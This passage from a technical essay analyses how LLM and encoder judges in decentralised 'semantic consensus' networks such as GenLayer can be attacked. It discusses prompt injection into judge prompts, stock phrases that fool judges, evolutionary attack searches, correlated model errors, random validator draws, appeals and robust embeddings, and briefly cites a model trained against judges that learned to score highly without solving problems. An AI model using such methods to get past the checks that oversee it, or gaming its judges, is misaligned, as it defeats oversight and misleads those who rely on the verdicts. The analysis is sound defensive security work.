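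A reported accuracy may have been measured on a different method from the one it is cited for. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to group answers and cites an accuracy of about 94% for such methods. The number and the description of the errors match the audit described earlier, in which an NLI classifier grouped the answers and a language model only checked the grouping. If this is the same audit, the 94% figure is not direct evidence about language models as judges.

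With a language model, the definition of equivalence depends on the prompt, and published prompts differ:

- *FactCorrector* (2026) tells the judge to reject a text that adds or removes critical information. One of its examples treats "She bought a car yesterday" as different from "She bought a red car yesterday".
- Vashurin and colleagues grade answers against a reference and tell the judge to accept "harmless extra detail".
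- *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells the judge to ignore expressions of uncertainty, so "I guess Paris is the capital of France" counts as equivalent to a plain statement.
- Liang and colleagues require five conditions, including mutual entailment, no added information and no missing essentials. They also give the judge the correct answer, which a committee would not have.

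Each instruction suits its original purpose, but some would help an attacker. A judge that ignores uncertainty would merge "The leak may have caused the illness" with "The leak caused the illness". A judge that accepts harmless detail must decide what is harmless, and a dishonest participant will try to make a damaging detail look minor.

Language models used as judges are also vulnerable to prompt injection, because the answers appear in the same prompt as the judge's instructions. A classifier may misclassify text that contains hidden instructions, but it cannot follow them. Restricting the judge's output to "0" or "1" does not prevent the attack, because the attacker only needs to change a 0 to a 1.

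A common precaution is to tell the model to treat the supplied text as data, not instructions. Vashurin and colleagues include this warning in the prompts that generate missing story details, but not in those that grade answers. The warning is only text in the prompt, and they did not test it against an attacker.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, the judge receives all the answers in one prompt and assigns each a group number. Hidden instructions in one hostile answer could therefore influence how the judge groups the honest answers with each other. If the judge instead compares two answers at a time, those instructions can affect only the comparisons that include the hostile answer.

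### Possible repairs

*Comparing all pairs* means that a cluster no longer depends on a single representative. A cluster would count only if every member matched every other, so "2000" could no longer join January to February. Ten answers require 90 entailment tests, which is manageable for a committee, but the number grows quickly with more answers. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 100 answers per question and used only a fifth of one large dataset, partly because of the number of model calls.

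The stricter rule also splits more honest groups. Suppose any two honest answers with the same meaning pass the check 95% of the time, independently of other pairs. In a group of five, the other four would all match one representative 81% of the time, but all ten pairs would pass only 60% of the time. A hostile answer would have to match four honest answers instead of one, though this may add little difficulty if the honest answers are worded alike.

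*Checking sentence by sentence* addresses dilution if the lowest-scoring sentence, rather than the average, decides the result. In the earlier example, the score of 0.05 would then be enough to reject the answer. But every sentence is another chance to reject a faithful answer. If the check wrongly rejects 3% of good sentences, independently of one another, it will reject 26% of good ten-sentence answers. Sentences can also lose their meaning in isolation, for example when "it" refers to something in the previous sentence.

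*Splitting answers into atomic claims* goes further by turning each answer into short statements that the software can check one at a time. The false rationale in the glacier example stated that mining dust melted a quarter of the glacier between 1980 and 2020. It makes separate claims about how much ice disappeared, when it disappeared, and what caused the loss. Only the claim about the cause is false, and it would now have to pass the entailment check on its own.

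This depends on the model that splits the answer into claims. If it turns "Lead levels fell because the plant closed" into "Lead levels fell" and "The plant closed", both claims may be true, but the false causal link between them is lost. The comparison must also run in both directions, or an answer could leave out an important exception without failing any test. But honest participants often choose different evidence, so requiring every claim to appear in every answer would reject many honest answers.

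*Checking against the source* avoids that conflict because each answer has to agree with the evidence rather than with the other answers. Honest participants can then give different reasons, as long as the evidence supports them. The check would catch the reference to mining dust, which the cited survey never mentions. It would not catch a selective answer made up only of true statements, or a false statement that appears in the source.

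Nie et al. and Jin et al. tested retraining on adversarial examples directly against attackers and measured limited gains. Published attacks on NLI models mostly target single pairs of texts, and no comparable test of claim splitting or all-pairs comparison seems to exist.

Xu and Ounis included a language model judge among the filters they tried against verdict-preserving attacks. Those attacks cited only real evidence, so a source check would have to test whether the evidence supports the reasoning, not just whether the citation exists.

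## Does it help to use different models?

An attack tuned to one model may fail on another, so a network could have several different models check each answer. This helps less if the models make the same mistakes, or if an attacker can find one text that fools most of them.

### The jury theorem with hostile voters

The argument for large committees goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied group decisions in 1785. Suppose each of n voters chooses between two options and independently picks the right one with probability p. The majority is right with probability

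P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is 0.6, a majority of 5 voters is right 68% of the time, a majority of 25 is right 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. If p is below 0.5, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

JM, who writes about GenLayer's design, applies the theorem to its validators in *The Challenges of Semantic Consensus* (2025). Let α be the share of validators that are hostile and always vote the other way. Honest votes for the option that should win then make up (1 − α)p of the total. They need to reach half, which gives

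p ≥ 1 / (2(1 − α))

p must exceed 0.556 with 10% hostile validators and 0.714 with 30%. At the limit itself, even a very large committee does no better than a coin toss. Small committees need p to be well above this limit. If p is 0.8 and one of five validators is hostile, the honest option wins 82% of the time, compared with 94% if all five are honest. With the same p and ten hostile validators out of fifty, it wins 99% of the time.

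In this version, p is the probability that an honest validator votes with the eventual majority, which is the decision a group of validators would settle on as it kept growing. JM stresses that p is not the probability of being right. The theorem therefore shows that a committee will usually reproduce the opinion of the wider population of validators. If an attacker finds a text that misleads most of that population, a larger committee will reproduce the error more reliably.

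### Random seeds and chosen texts

JM argues that validators running the same model still vote independently if each uses its own random seed, the number that determines the random choices a model makes while writing. This is a reply to the objection that such validators will make the same mistakes. The post compares their votes to two rolls of the same die, which may be biased, but the first roll doesn't affect the second.

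Validators that use the same model vote independently on any given text, but their votes are correlated across texts because some texts mislead the model far more often than others. Suppose the model accepts half of all false answers with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Two validators will agree on 82% of false answers, compared with 50% for two independent coin tosses.

An attacker chooses the text and can first test drafts on a private copy of the model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of models that judge whether other models' outputs are harmful, points out that trying many drafts raises the chance of finding one that the judge gets wrong. If a model wrongly accepts 2% of an attacker's drafts, an attacker who tries 50 has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works.

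Suppose the attacker has found an answer that fools one model 70% of the time but a second model only 20% of the time. The table gives the probability that a majority accepts the answer.

| Validators | All run the first model | Each runs either model with equal chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 45% |
| 5 | 84% | 41% |
| 25 | 98% | 31% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 16% |

Adding copies of the first model helps the attacker. Mixing the models lowers the average acceptance rate to 45%, so large committees tend to reject the answer, although a committee of five still accepts it 41% of the time. If the second model accepted the answer more than 30% of the time, or if more than 60% of validators ran the first model, the average would exceed 50% and larger committees would again be more likely to accept the answer.

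Gaps of this size between models do occur. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would accept stock phrases containing no answer as matching a reference answer. One such phrase passed on 73% of a set of general questions with LLaMA3-70B, 67% with Qwen2.5-72B, 29% with GPT-4o and 0.5% with Claude 4. These figures don't measure how often a model would accept the phrase in repeated votes on one question, but they show that two popular models can share a weakness that a third hardly has. The paper also found that majority voting was not a reliable defence and could make the problem worse.

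JM concedes that validators with the same model may independently converge on a biased decision, and proposes giving them different instructions, so that one reads the text as a sceptical lawyer and another as an auditor. GenLayer would also vary the structure of the prompt for each transaction, so that an attacker cannot prepare for it. The choice of prompt template alone can shift a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points, according to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). But JM goes too far in concluding that precomputed attacks become impossible, because the attacker's text only has to work under enough of the prompts to win a majority.

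### Committees of different judges

Maloyan and Namiot (2025) began the most direct test of mixed committees in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, and Maloyan (2026) continued it in a doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*. The judges scored texts or chose the better of two, and the attacker hid material in a text to change the result. An attack succeeded if it moved the score by at least two points or reversed the choice.

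The strongest attack used an evolutionary search. It started with 50 versions of a text, kept the ones that worked best, combined and altered them, and repeated this for 20 generations, which took 1,000 queries to the target model.

| Judge | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B alone | 73.8% |
| GPT-4 alone | 45.7% |
| Claude-3-Opus alone | 42.9% |
| Three different models | 39.4% |
| Five different models | 26.8% |
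| Seven different models | 19.3% |

Maloyan reports a drop from 73.8% to 19.3%, measured from the most vulnerable judge. Attacks succeeded against the committee of three almost as often as against Claude-3-Opus, and against the committee of seven a little less than half as often. Committees of models from one family helped substantially less in preliminary experiments, but the thesis gives no figures for these.

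The attacker's choice of target model matters even more. The search algorithm uses all its queries on a single target model, not on the committee's combined verdict. Maloyan attributes the committee's success to such attacks transferring only partly between models. Among the open models, 50.5% to 62.6% of successful attacks also worked on another model.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. If one text could fool each of the five models that Maloyan tested individually as often as a text tuned to that model, and the models made independent mistakes, a majority of the five would fail 66% of the time rather than 26.8%. The experiment therefore shows that a committee resists an attack built for one judge. An attacker who searches for a text that works on several members might do considerably better.

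The voting rule may also have contributed. Maloyan and Namiot required 60% agreement for a decision. Three of five votes meet that threshold, but four of seven do not, so an attacker would have needed five votes to control the largest committee. Four votes would still have let it block a decision.

### Semantic Quorum Assurance

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* applies mixed committees to AI agents that manage cloud computers. An agent proposes a change, such as deleting old backups, and a group of validators decides whether it is safe. The design measures how often validators go wrong together. Let Fᵢ be 1 when validator i misjudges a proposal and 0 when it does not. The correlation between two validators' failures is

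ρᵢⱼ = Cov(Fᵢ, Fⱼ) / √(Var(Fᵢ) × Var(Fⱼ))

The covariance in the numerator is positive when the two validators tend to fail on the same proposals. ρ is 0 when their failures are uncorrelated and 1 when they always fail together. The system estimates ρ from past cases and doesn't put two validators in the same group if their correlation is above a limit, which is lower for riskier proposals. It also mixes model families and roles, such as security auditor and database administrator. Validators with a good record get more weight, and certain roles can veto a change.

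The researchers tested the system on 120 unsafe proposals, each with five random seeds. They then removed one feature at a time.

| Configuration | Unsafe proposals approved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.3% |
| Without confidence weighting | 2.1% |
| Without vetoes | 3.7% |
| Without diversity | 6.9% |
| With generic roles | 14.8% |
| Proposing agent checks its own work | 18.5% |
| One model for all validators | 21.0% |

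The full system made about two errors in 600 trials. But comparing it with a one-model group exaggerates the effect of using different models, because that group used only a compact model, while the full system could also use two larger, leading ones.

A simulation helps to separate these effects. The researchers resampled the validators' results while setting the correlation between failures to different levels.

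| Correlation between failures | Full system approves | One-model group approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 8.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 13.6% |
| 0.75 | 2.6% | 18.8% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 21.0% |

Lower correlation clearly helps. But at every level the full system approves far fewer unsafe proposals than the one-model group, so much of its advantage must come from better models, specialised roles and vetoes.

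The roles offer some support for JM's idea of varying the instructions, but perhaps not for the reason given. With generic roles, validators also rejected 15.1% of safe proposals, up from 3.1%, so specialised instructions may have made each validator more accurate without making its errors more independent.

None of these results measure how well the validators resist a deliberate attack. The unsafe proposals came from templates, such as one for deleting the only usable backup, and nobody optimised their wording to win approval.

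### Mistakes that different models share

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether a panel of different models makes independent errors when judging entailment. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 sentence pairs as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The correct label for each pair was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation where the models erred independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

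Kohli converts the average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 judges and φ = 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Adding judges with the same average correlation cannot raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

Choosing models from different companies made little difference. Pairs of models from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature left the effective number of votes almost unchanged, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Kohli did not test role instructions.

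The sentence pairs were unusually hard, and some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. About half of the unanimous errors were wrongly predicted contradictions. In a two-way entailment test, that mistake would split equivalent answers, not merge different ones, so it is more useful to an attacker for blocking agreement than for getting a false answer accepted.

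Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where chance would give 33%, and 42% on the other, where chance would give 13%. On the second leaderboard, being from the same company raised the rate by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same basic architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong option when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Replacing weak validators with strong ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to outvote.

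Models with different brand names aren't necessarily different, either. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A network that counts brands could wrongly treat the answers from such a pair as independent.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile-defence system, without discussing the work. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed in a million tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. Some programmers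 had made the same mistake in geometry, such as forgetting that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Critics disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Knight and Leveson concluded that using several versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but their data show that it can still work well. At most eight programs failed on the same test, so a majority of all 27 would have been right every time. In contrast, all nine of Kohli's judges failed together on 5% of the pairs, so a majority vote would have been wrong on those.

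### Attacks that carry over

We can't tell from models' shared errors on ordinary text whether a deliberate attack on one will work on another. Attacks that use an encoder's internal parameters to optimise a string of words often fail on other encoders. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that texts made to attack one search encoder generally did not work on others. In *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025), the success rate of one attack fell from 71.2% to zero when the encoder changed, though other methods still worked.

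Using different encoders gives less protection against attacks when the encoders share a design. Ben-Tov and Sharif saw attacks carry over between Arctic and E5, which have similar architectures, and *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports the same within the Qwen family. These attacks were not designed to work on several encoders, but newer ones are. *Someone Hid It* (2026) trains its attack on a substitute model so that it will work on encoders the attacker cannot access.

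Attacks on judges depend less on the details of one model, because many judges follow the same kinds of instructions. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that one combined attack was the most effective against all four judges in its main comparison, and that more elaborately optimised attacks did not necessarily carry over better between judges. Even combining different types of checker leaves gaps. In *Illusions of Relevance* (2025), some of the same texts fooled an encoder, a GPT-4o judge and a model that re-ranks search results.

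An attacker who knows which models are on a committee can also test a text on all of them before submitting it. *SEP-Attack* (2026) reviews earlier methods that choose word changes by their effect on several text classifiers at once. Those methods had low success rates, so fooling a whole group is harder than fooling one member, but a mixed committee still has to withstand such attacks.

Using different models probably helps least against answers that reach the correct verdict through false reasoning. These answers have the same verdict, evidence and vocabulary as honest ones, so a second encoder would also tend to treat the two as similar.

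### The cost to honest participants

When different models write the answers, the honest answers lie farther apart, which makes a semantic cluster harder to form. The Gaia measurements allow a rough estimate of this effect. A single Llama answer typically lay 0.24 from the mean of that model's answers, and that mean lay 0.31 from a Gemma model's mean. If Gemma's answers varied as much as Llama's, answers from an even mix of the two would typically lie 0.29 from their common mean, about a fifth farther than with one model. Long rationales may differ more.

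A network can avoid this drawback by mixing the models that judge answers instead of the models that write them. In GenLayer's non-comparative check, for example, validators only accept or reject the leader's text, so their own writing styles don't matter. The network still has to run the extra judges, and Maloyan estimates that seven models need about seven times the computation of one.

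## Does it help to choose the checkers at random?

An attacker who knows in advance who will check an answer can bribe those validators, knock their computers offline, or write the answer to suit the models they run. If anyone can join the network, the attacker can also try to fill the committee with its own validators. If the validators are chosen at random, the attacker has no fixed group to prepare for.

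Athens, Florence and Venice chose officials by lot, a practice called sortition, and courts still choose juries this way. *Algorand* (Chen and Micali, 2016) adapted sortition to a blockchain whose users take turns approving new blocks, which are batches of payments added to the shared record.

### A draw that nobody can predict or rig

A decentralised network has no trusted official to draw lots. Random numbers taken from the latest block can be manipulated, because participants choose some of the block's contents. Chen and Micali point out that an attacker could slightly change a payment to get a different draw. Even with a thousandth of the money in the system, the attacker could privately try thousands of payments until one made its own account the next leader, and repeat this every round. A fair draw is also unsafe if everyone sees the result early, because the attacker can then corrupt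 the chosen members before they vote.

Algorand solves both problems with a *verifiable random function* (VRF), which uses a secret key to produce a random-looking number and a proof that the number is genuine. Gilad, Hemo and colleagues, in *Algorand*, a later paper on the same system, describe the draw:

1. Each round has a public random number, the seed. A user selected to propose the previous block computes it from an earlier seed, with a key chosen well beforehand, and so cannot try out alternatives.
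2. Every user applies the VRF to the seed with their own secret key.
3. The result determines how many seats the user gets, if any. The chance of a seat rises with the user's money, so an owner of 10% of the money gets 10% of the seats on average.
4. Selected users send their votes with the proof. Anyone can check it using the sender's public key.
5. The next step of the protocol uses a new committee.

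Outsiders learn who the members are only when the votes have already been sent, and each member votes only once. Splitting money among many accounts doesn't increase an attacker's chances.

Because users draw separately, the size of the committee varies. Algorand aims for 26 block proposers so that it almost certainly gets at least one and no more than 70. A network that aimed for five validators this way would get fewer than three about 12% of the time.

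*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a system for checking that nodes ran the model they promised, fixes the committee's size by having one scheduler draw the members. The scheduler applies its verifiable random function (VRF) to a hash of the user's request and publishes the proof. As described, however, the draw depends only on the request, the stage of the computation, the number of candidates and the scheduler's key. A scheduler colluding with a client could reword the request in private until the draw favoured them. With 20% of candidates hostile, the pair would need about 17 attempts on average to get a hostile majority on a committee of five. Adding a random number to the draw, published after the request and controlled by neither of them, would prevent this.

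GenLayer also uses a verifiable random function to select validators in each round, according to its *Making AI on the Blockchain Safe*. GenLayer's *Universal Attacks* explains that this makes it hard for attackers to predict which validators, and therefore which models, will judge a transaction. But the leader is one of the selected validators, so if it can find out who the others are and which models they run, it can tailor its answer to them after the draw. It would be safer to draw the other validators only after the leader has committed to an answer.

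### The chance of a hostile majority

Let β be the hostile share of the pool, measured by money if the draw is weighted by money. A committee with an odd number of seats, k, has a hostile majority with probability

P = Σ C(k, j) βʲ(1 − β)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than k/2

For five seats and β = 0.2, the chances of three, four and five hostile members are 5.12%, 0.64% and 0.03%, for a total of 5.8%.

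| Committee size | 20% hostile | 30% hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% | 16.3% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 7.8% |
| 23 | 0.06% | 2.1% |

This binomial formula assumes that filling one seat does not change the odds for the next. It suits Algorand, where a rich account can hold several seats. If each validator can sit only once, every hostile member drawn leaves fewer hostile candidates for the other seats. For n candidates, f of them hostile, Wang and colleagues use the formula for sampling without replacement:

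P = Σ C(f, j) C(n − f, k − j) / C(n, k), summed over every j greater than k/2

If 20% of the candidates are hostile and five checkers are chosen at random, the chance of a hostile majority is 3.2% for a pool of 20, 5.3% for 100 and 5.7% for 1,000. Pool size therefore matters mainly in small networks. In a pool of ten with two hostile members, a hostile majority is impossible because it would need three.

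A 5.8% chance is about one committee in 17. Hostile validators run by the same operator know how many seats they hold, so they can cheat only when they have at least three and vote honestly the rest of the time. They hold at least two seats on 26% of committees, where one honest validator's mistake can block an honest result.

### Sealed votes

GenLayer's validators submit encrypted votes and reveal them later, a procedure called commit-reveal. This stops validators from copying each other's votes or changing their own after seeing the others. Without it, a hostile voter could wait to see whether it could create a tie, and so exploit the flaw in H-CSC deliberately.

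Sealing votes does not stop validators from agreeing on them beforehand. In *The Challenges of Semantic Consensus*, JM argues that anonymous validators have too little time to make such agreements and do not know who else is on the committee. But an operator who runs several validators can coordinate their votes without negotiating with anyone.

A lazy validator can also accept every answer without seeing any votes, since most answers are honest. In *Announcing Testnet Bradbury*, a January 2026 post about a test version of its network, GenLayer estimates that paying validators 60 to 100 times the cost of running the model would make laziness unprofitable. It planned to test this estimate on the network.

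The payment rules reward agreement with the majority, which is a problem when errors are subtle. JM gives the example of validators who must say whether a dog in a photograph is black. Since they cannot see each other's votes, the photograph is their best guide to what the others will say. The rules work when the evidence is that obvious. But a validator that notices a false detail in a long rationale may reasonably expect the other four to miss it. If they do, it would lose money by rejecting the answer.

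### What an appeal adds

After a GenLayer committee accepts a result, anyone can appeal within a set period by posting a bond. The first appeal increases the default committee from five validators to 11, and further appeals can eventually bring in every validator. GenLayer's *Appeals Process* explains that the new validators first decide whether to reopen the case. If they reopen it, a new leader produces a new result, and the original and new validators vote on it together. Appellants receive a reward if they were right and may lose their bond if they were wrong.

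Another GenLayer guide instead describes the larger group as "fresh", which would make appeals considerably safer. Suppose 20% of all validators are hostile and three of them have captured a committee of five. An entirely new committee of 11 would have a hostile majority 1.2% of the time. If six new validators join the original five, the attackers need only three of the new six for a majority, which happens 9.9% of the time. The figure rises to 13% if we include cases where the first committee had four or five hostile members.

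Whether anybody appeals matters even more. Let c₁ be the chance that attackers capture the first committee and get a wrong result accepted, d the chance that someone appeals it, and c₂ the chance that the attackers also win the appeal. With one round of appeal, the wrong result becomes final with probability

c₁ × (1 − d(1 − c₂))

| Chance that someone appeals | Original validators stay | Entirely new committee |
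|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| 100% | 0.75% | 0.07% |

In the Bradbury post, GenLayer calls the appellant's role "practically unexplored". It suggests that bots could look for split votes, or run a powerful model to predict how a larger committee would decide. A bot looking for split votes would detect a captured committee that splits three to two, but it would miss an answer that fools all the honest validators, because that vote is unanimous. The reward depends on winning, so even an appellant who sees the error has little reason to appeal if the larger committee would probably miss it too.

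Appeals work best when the injured party knows something is wrong. In VeriLLM, a worker whose honest output was rejected can ask for one re-check by a newly drawn committee. The worker knows it did the work and wants to be paid. A dishonest worker whose output was accepted has no reason to complain, so someone else would have to appeal. In the hurricane example, an insurer would look closely at a false report of landfall before paying. But a false rationale attached to a correct verdict may harm nobody until after the period for appeals has ended.

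Attackers can also use appeals to cause delay, because each appeal restarts the waiting period. Someone who expects to lose money when a result becomes final may decide that delaying it is worth losing the bond.

### Varying the check itself

A network can also randomise how each validator checks an answer. GenLayer calls its version *greyboxing*. GenLayer's *Greyboxing Documentation* lists three methods: switching between language models, randomising their settings and modifying prompts. It also provides simple filters that remove invisible characters and standardise spacing. Each node is responsible for its own greyboxing, because attackers could study a shared preset.

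JM reports no test of the claim that such variation rules out universal attacks, which are texts that work regardless of the model or prompt. GenLayer is more cautious in the Bradbury post, published a month later, acknowledging that researchers have found universal prompt injections that broke all language models and that more may appear. It still expects filters to make such attacks "exponentially more difficult", but leaves the benchmarks needed to measure improvements to future work.

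Researchers have measured a related defence against prompt injection. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, surround untrusted text with a pair of separators, markers that show the model where the text begins and ends. The software picks a pair at random for each request, so an attacker cannot be sure how to imitate the end marker. If the attacker knows all n pairs and guesses one, the attack succeeds with probability

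P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p̄

where p̄ is the average chance that an attack works despite a wrong guess. With 100 pairs and p̄ = 5%, P is 5.95%. Increasing the number of pairs to 1,000 lowers it only to 5.1%, because p̄ does not depend on guessing. The formula also allows only one guess per attempt, although a single text could contain several.

Wang and colleagues tested 1,200 texts based on 12 known attack methods and measured success rates from 1.8% on GPT-3.5 to 8.2% on Llama 3. An attacker could raise p̄ by searching for wording that works across many separators.

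Another weakness is that an attacker can reuse a separator once the model has leaked it. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, address this by generating a new pair of separators for every request. This cut the success rate of one attack on a Llama model from 88% to 38%, but the attack still succeeded that often against separators that nobody could have known in advance.

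Choosing a judge at random may not stop an attacker who optimises against all the candidates. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained to maximise the average score that four small models gave its solutions. It still learned to earn high scores without solving the problems properly, using strategies that worked across the judges. Choosing one of the four at random each time would give the same expected reward, so such strategies should also work against a random judge. However, the experiment did not test random choice, and one of the four judges was the model being trained.

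Tests against fixed attacks can make a defence look safer than it is. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* leaves tests against attackers who know the defence to future work. It also tested Alibaba's commercial judging service. Conventional attacks failed there, according to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, but an attack that combined optimised text with a long irrelevant ending raised average scores from about 1.5 to over 6.

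Choosing prompts at random can also let through more false answers. If a judge accepts false answers 10% of the time with one prompt and 50% with another, choosing between them at random gives 30%. The network would do better to use the first prompt every time, unless attackers could learn to exploit it.

A protocol that compares embeddings could choose its encoder at random, but all participants would have to use the same one in a given round to get the same clusters. The protocol would have to choose the encoder after participants submitted their answers, and each encoder would need its own threshold.

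Most of these measures target hidden instructions or unusual strings. A false rationale in ordinary language contains neither, and an accurate paraphrase of it will still be false.

### When one answer fools most candidates

Choosing validators at random protects against an attacker who controls particular ones, but much less against an answer that would fool most of the pool. An attacker with such an answer only needs to be chosen as leader, which happens 20% of the time if it controls 20% of the pool.

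The next table shows how often a randomly drawn committee would accept such an answer if 20% of validators were hostile and always accepted it. Each honest validator accepts it with the probability in the first column.

| Chance of fooling an honest validator | Committee of 5 | Committee of 11 | Committee of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.8% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 38.9% | 34.1% | 28.0% |
| 50% | 68.3% | 75.3% | 83.6% |

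If 20% of the validators in the pool are hostile, the jury theorem's limit puts the threshold at 37.5%. Appealing to a larger committee helps only below that threshold.

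## Do robust embeddings and robust averages help?

Random selection changes who checks an answer, but the same answers can fool every committee that uses the same encoder. A network could instead train the encoder to place hostile answers far from honest ones. It could also use a rule such as the median to combine embeddings or scores, which limits how far a hostile minority can move the result.

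### Training an encoder to push attacks away

Xu and Ounis trained an encoder called CRSE (Certified Robust Semantic Encoder) for H-CSC. They further trained a version of E5, a public encoder, on 488 Wikipedia passages about science and technology. GPT-4o generated poisoned texts that reversed a claim, dropped a qualifier, turned a correlation into a cause or invented a detail, while keeping the original's structure and length almost unchanged.

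*Contrastive training* moves the embeddings of honest texts together and pushes the poisoned ones away. In its simplest form, it minimises

loss = −log( exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) )

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between two honest texts, each s⁻ is the similarity between an honest text and one that should be far from it, and τ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose two honest texts have a similarity of 0.9 and a poisoned text has a similarity of 0.8 to one of them. With τ = 0.2, the loss is 0.47. If training lowers that second similarity to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.05.

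Xu and Ounis lowered τ from about 0.20 to 0.12 during training, which concentrates training on the poisoned texts that are hardest to tell apart. A poisoned text with a similarity of 0.8 counts 12 times as much as one with a similarity of 0.3 when τ is 0.20, and 65 times as much when τ is 0.12.

On a benchmark of poisoned texts that changed the verdict, CRSE reached an AUROC of 0.9946, so a randomly chosen attack almost always lay farther from the centre than a randomly chosen honest answer. Xu and Ounis are still checking how many test rounds that figure covers.

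### The same encoder when the verdict stays the same

CRSE did much worse against the verdict-preserving attacks described earlier. Xu and Ounis tested it on 200 of these attacks and 400 honest answers, covering 50 claims about climate change.

| Attack | Style | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope shift | Plain | 0.631 | 0% |
| Scope shift | Imitating | 0.621 | 2% |
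| Reasoning substitution | Plain | 0.744 | 6% |
| Reasoning substitution | Imitating | 0.724 | 8% |

Xu and Ounis attribute the drop to training, which teaches encoders to ignore differences in wording and respond to topic and stance. A scope shift changes neither topic nor stance, so the encoder treats the altered answer as a paraphrase of the original.

This is probably only part of the explanation. CRSE's training did target similar changes, since its examples included missing qualifiers and false causes. The encoder also reached an AUROC of 0.917 in a smaller experiment where the attackers kept the verdict but had only a general instruction to corrupt the reasoning. That experiment had just 16 attacks, and its honest answers were less scattered. Separation therefore seems to depend on how subtle the attack is and how much honest answers vary, as well as on whether the verdict changes.

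Xu and Ounis no longer recommend a stronger encoder as a fix. They tested only one, so a better-trained encoder might still improve on these figures. But any filter that relies on embeddings alone will fail when hostile messages are embedded close to honest ones.

### Training against word substitutions

Earlier work on robust embeddings dealt with a narrower attack, the kind of synonym substitution that TextFooler carries out. Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, adjusted the embeddings of individual words. For each word w, their method minimises

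average distance from w to its synonyms − average distance from w to random other words + α

Distances to the random words count only up to the limit α, so that training does not keep pushing them away forever.

On film reviews, one attack cut a small neural network's accuracy from 89.7% to 0.6%. After the new training, the network scored 81.1% under attack and 88.1% on unaltered reviews. On Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, the training raised accuracy under the same attack from 1.1% to 56.7%, while accuracy on unaltered text fell by about three points.

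Yang and colleagues set out to resist attacks that could only replace a word with one from a list of up to eight synonyms, and the training used the same lists. An attacker on a committee isn't limited to such lists. The random words in the formula will also seldom be near misses, such as "because" in place of "after". For a committee, this kind of training would mainly help keep honest paraphrases together, which reduces wrong splits. It would protect less against a changed cause or date.

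### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Training can improve results but guarantees nothing. *Randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee by running a classifier on many randomly altered copies of a text and taking the most common label. If that label has a large enough lead, a small change to the text cannot overturn it.

The simplest version for text hides random words. Suppose a text has n words and each copy shows only s of them. If an attacker changes d words, the chance that a copy shows at least one changed word is

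Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

The attack leaves all other copies unchanged, so a label's share of the vote can change by at most Δ, and a lead of more than 2Δ is safe. With ten words, of which each copy shows three, Δ is 0.30 for one changed word and 0.53 for two. If the winning label leads by 90% to 10%, the guarantee covers one changed word but not two, because the lead of 0.80 is more than 0.60 but less than 1.07.

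Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, replace words with synonyms instead of hiding them. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model shortens the text to its most important words.
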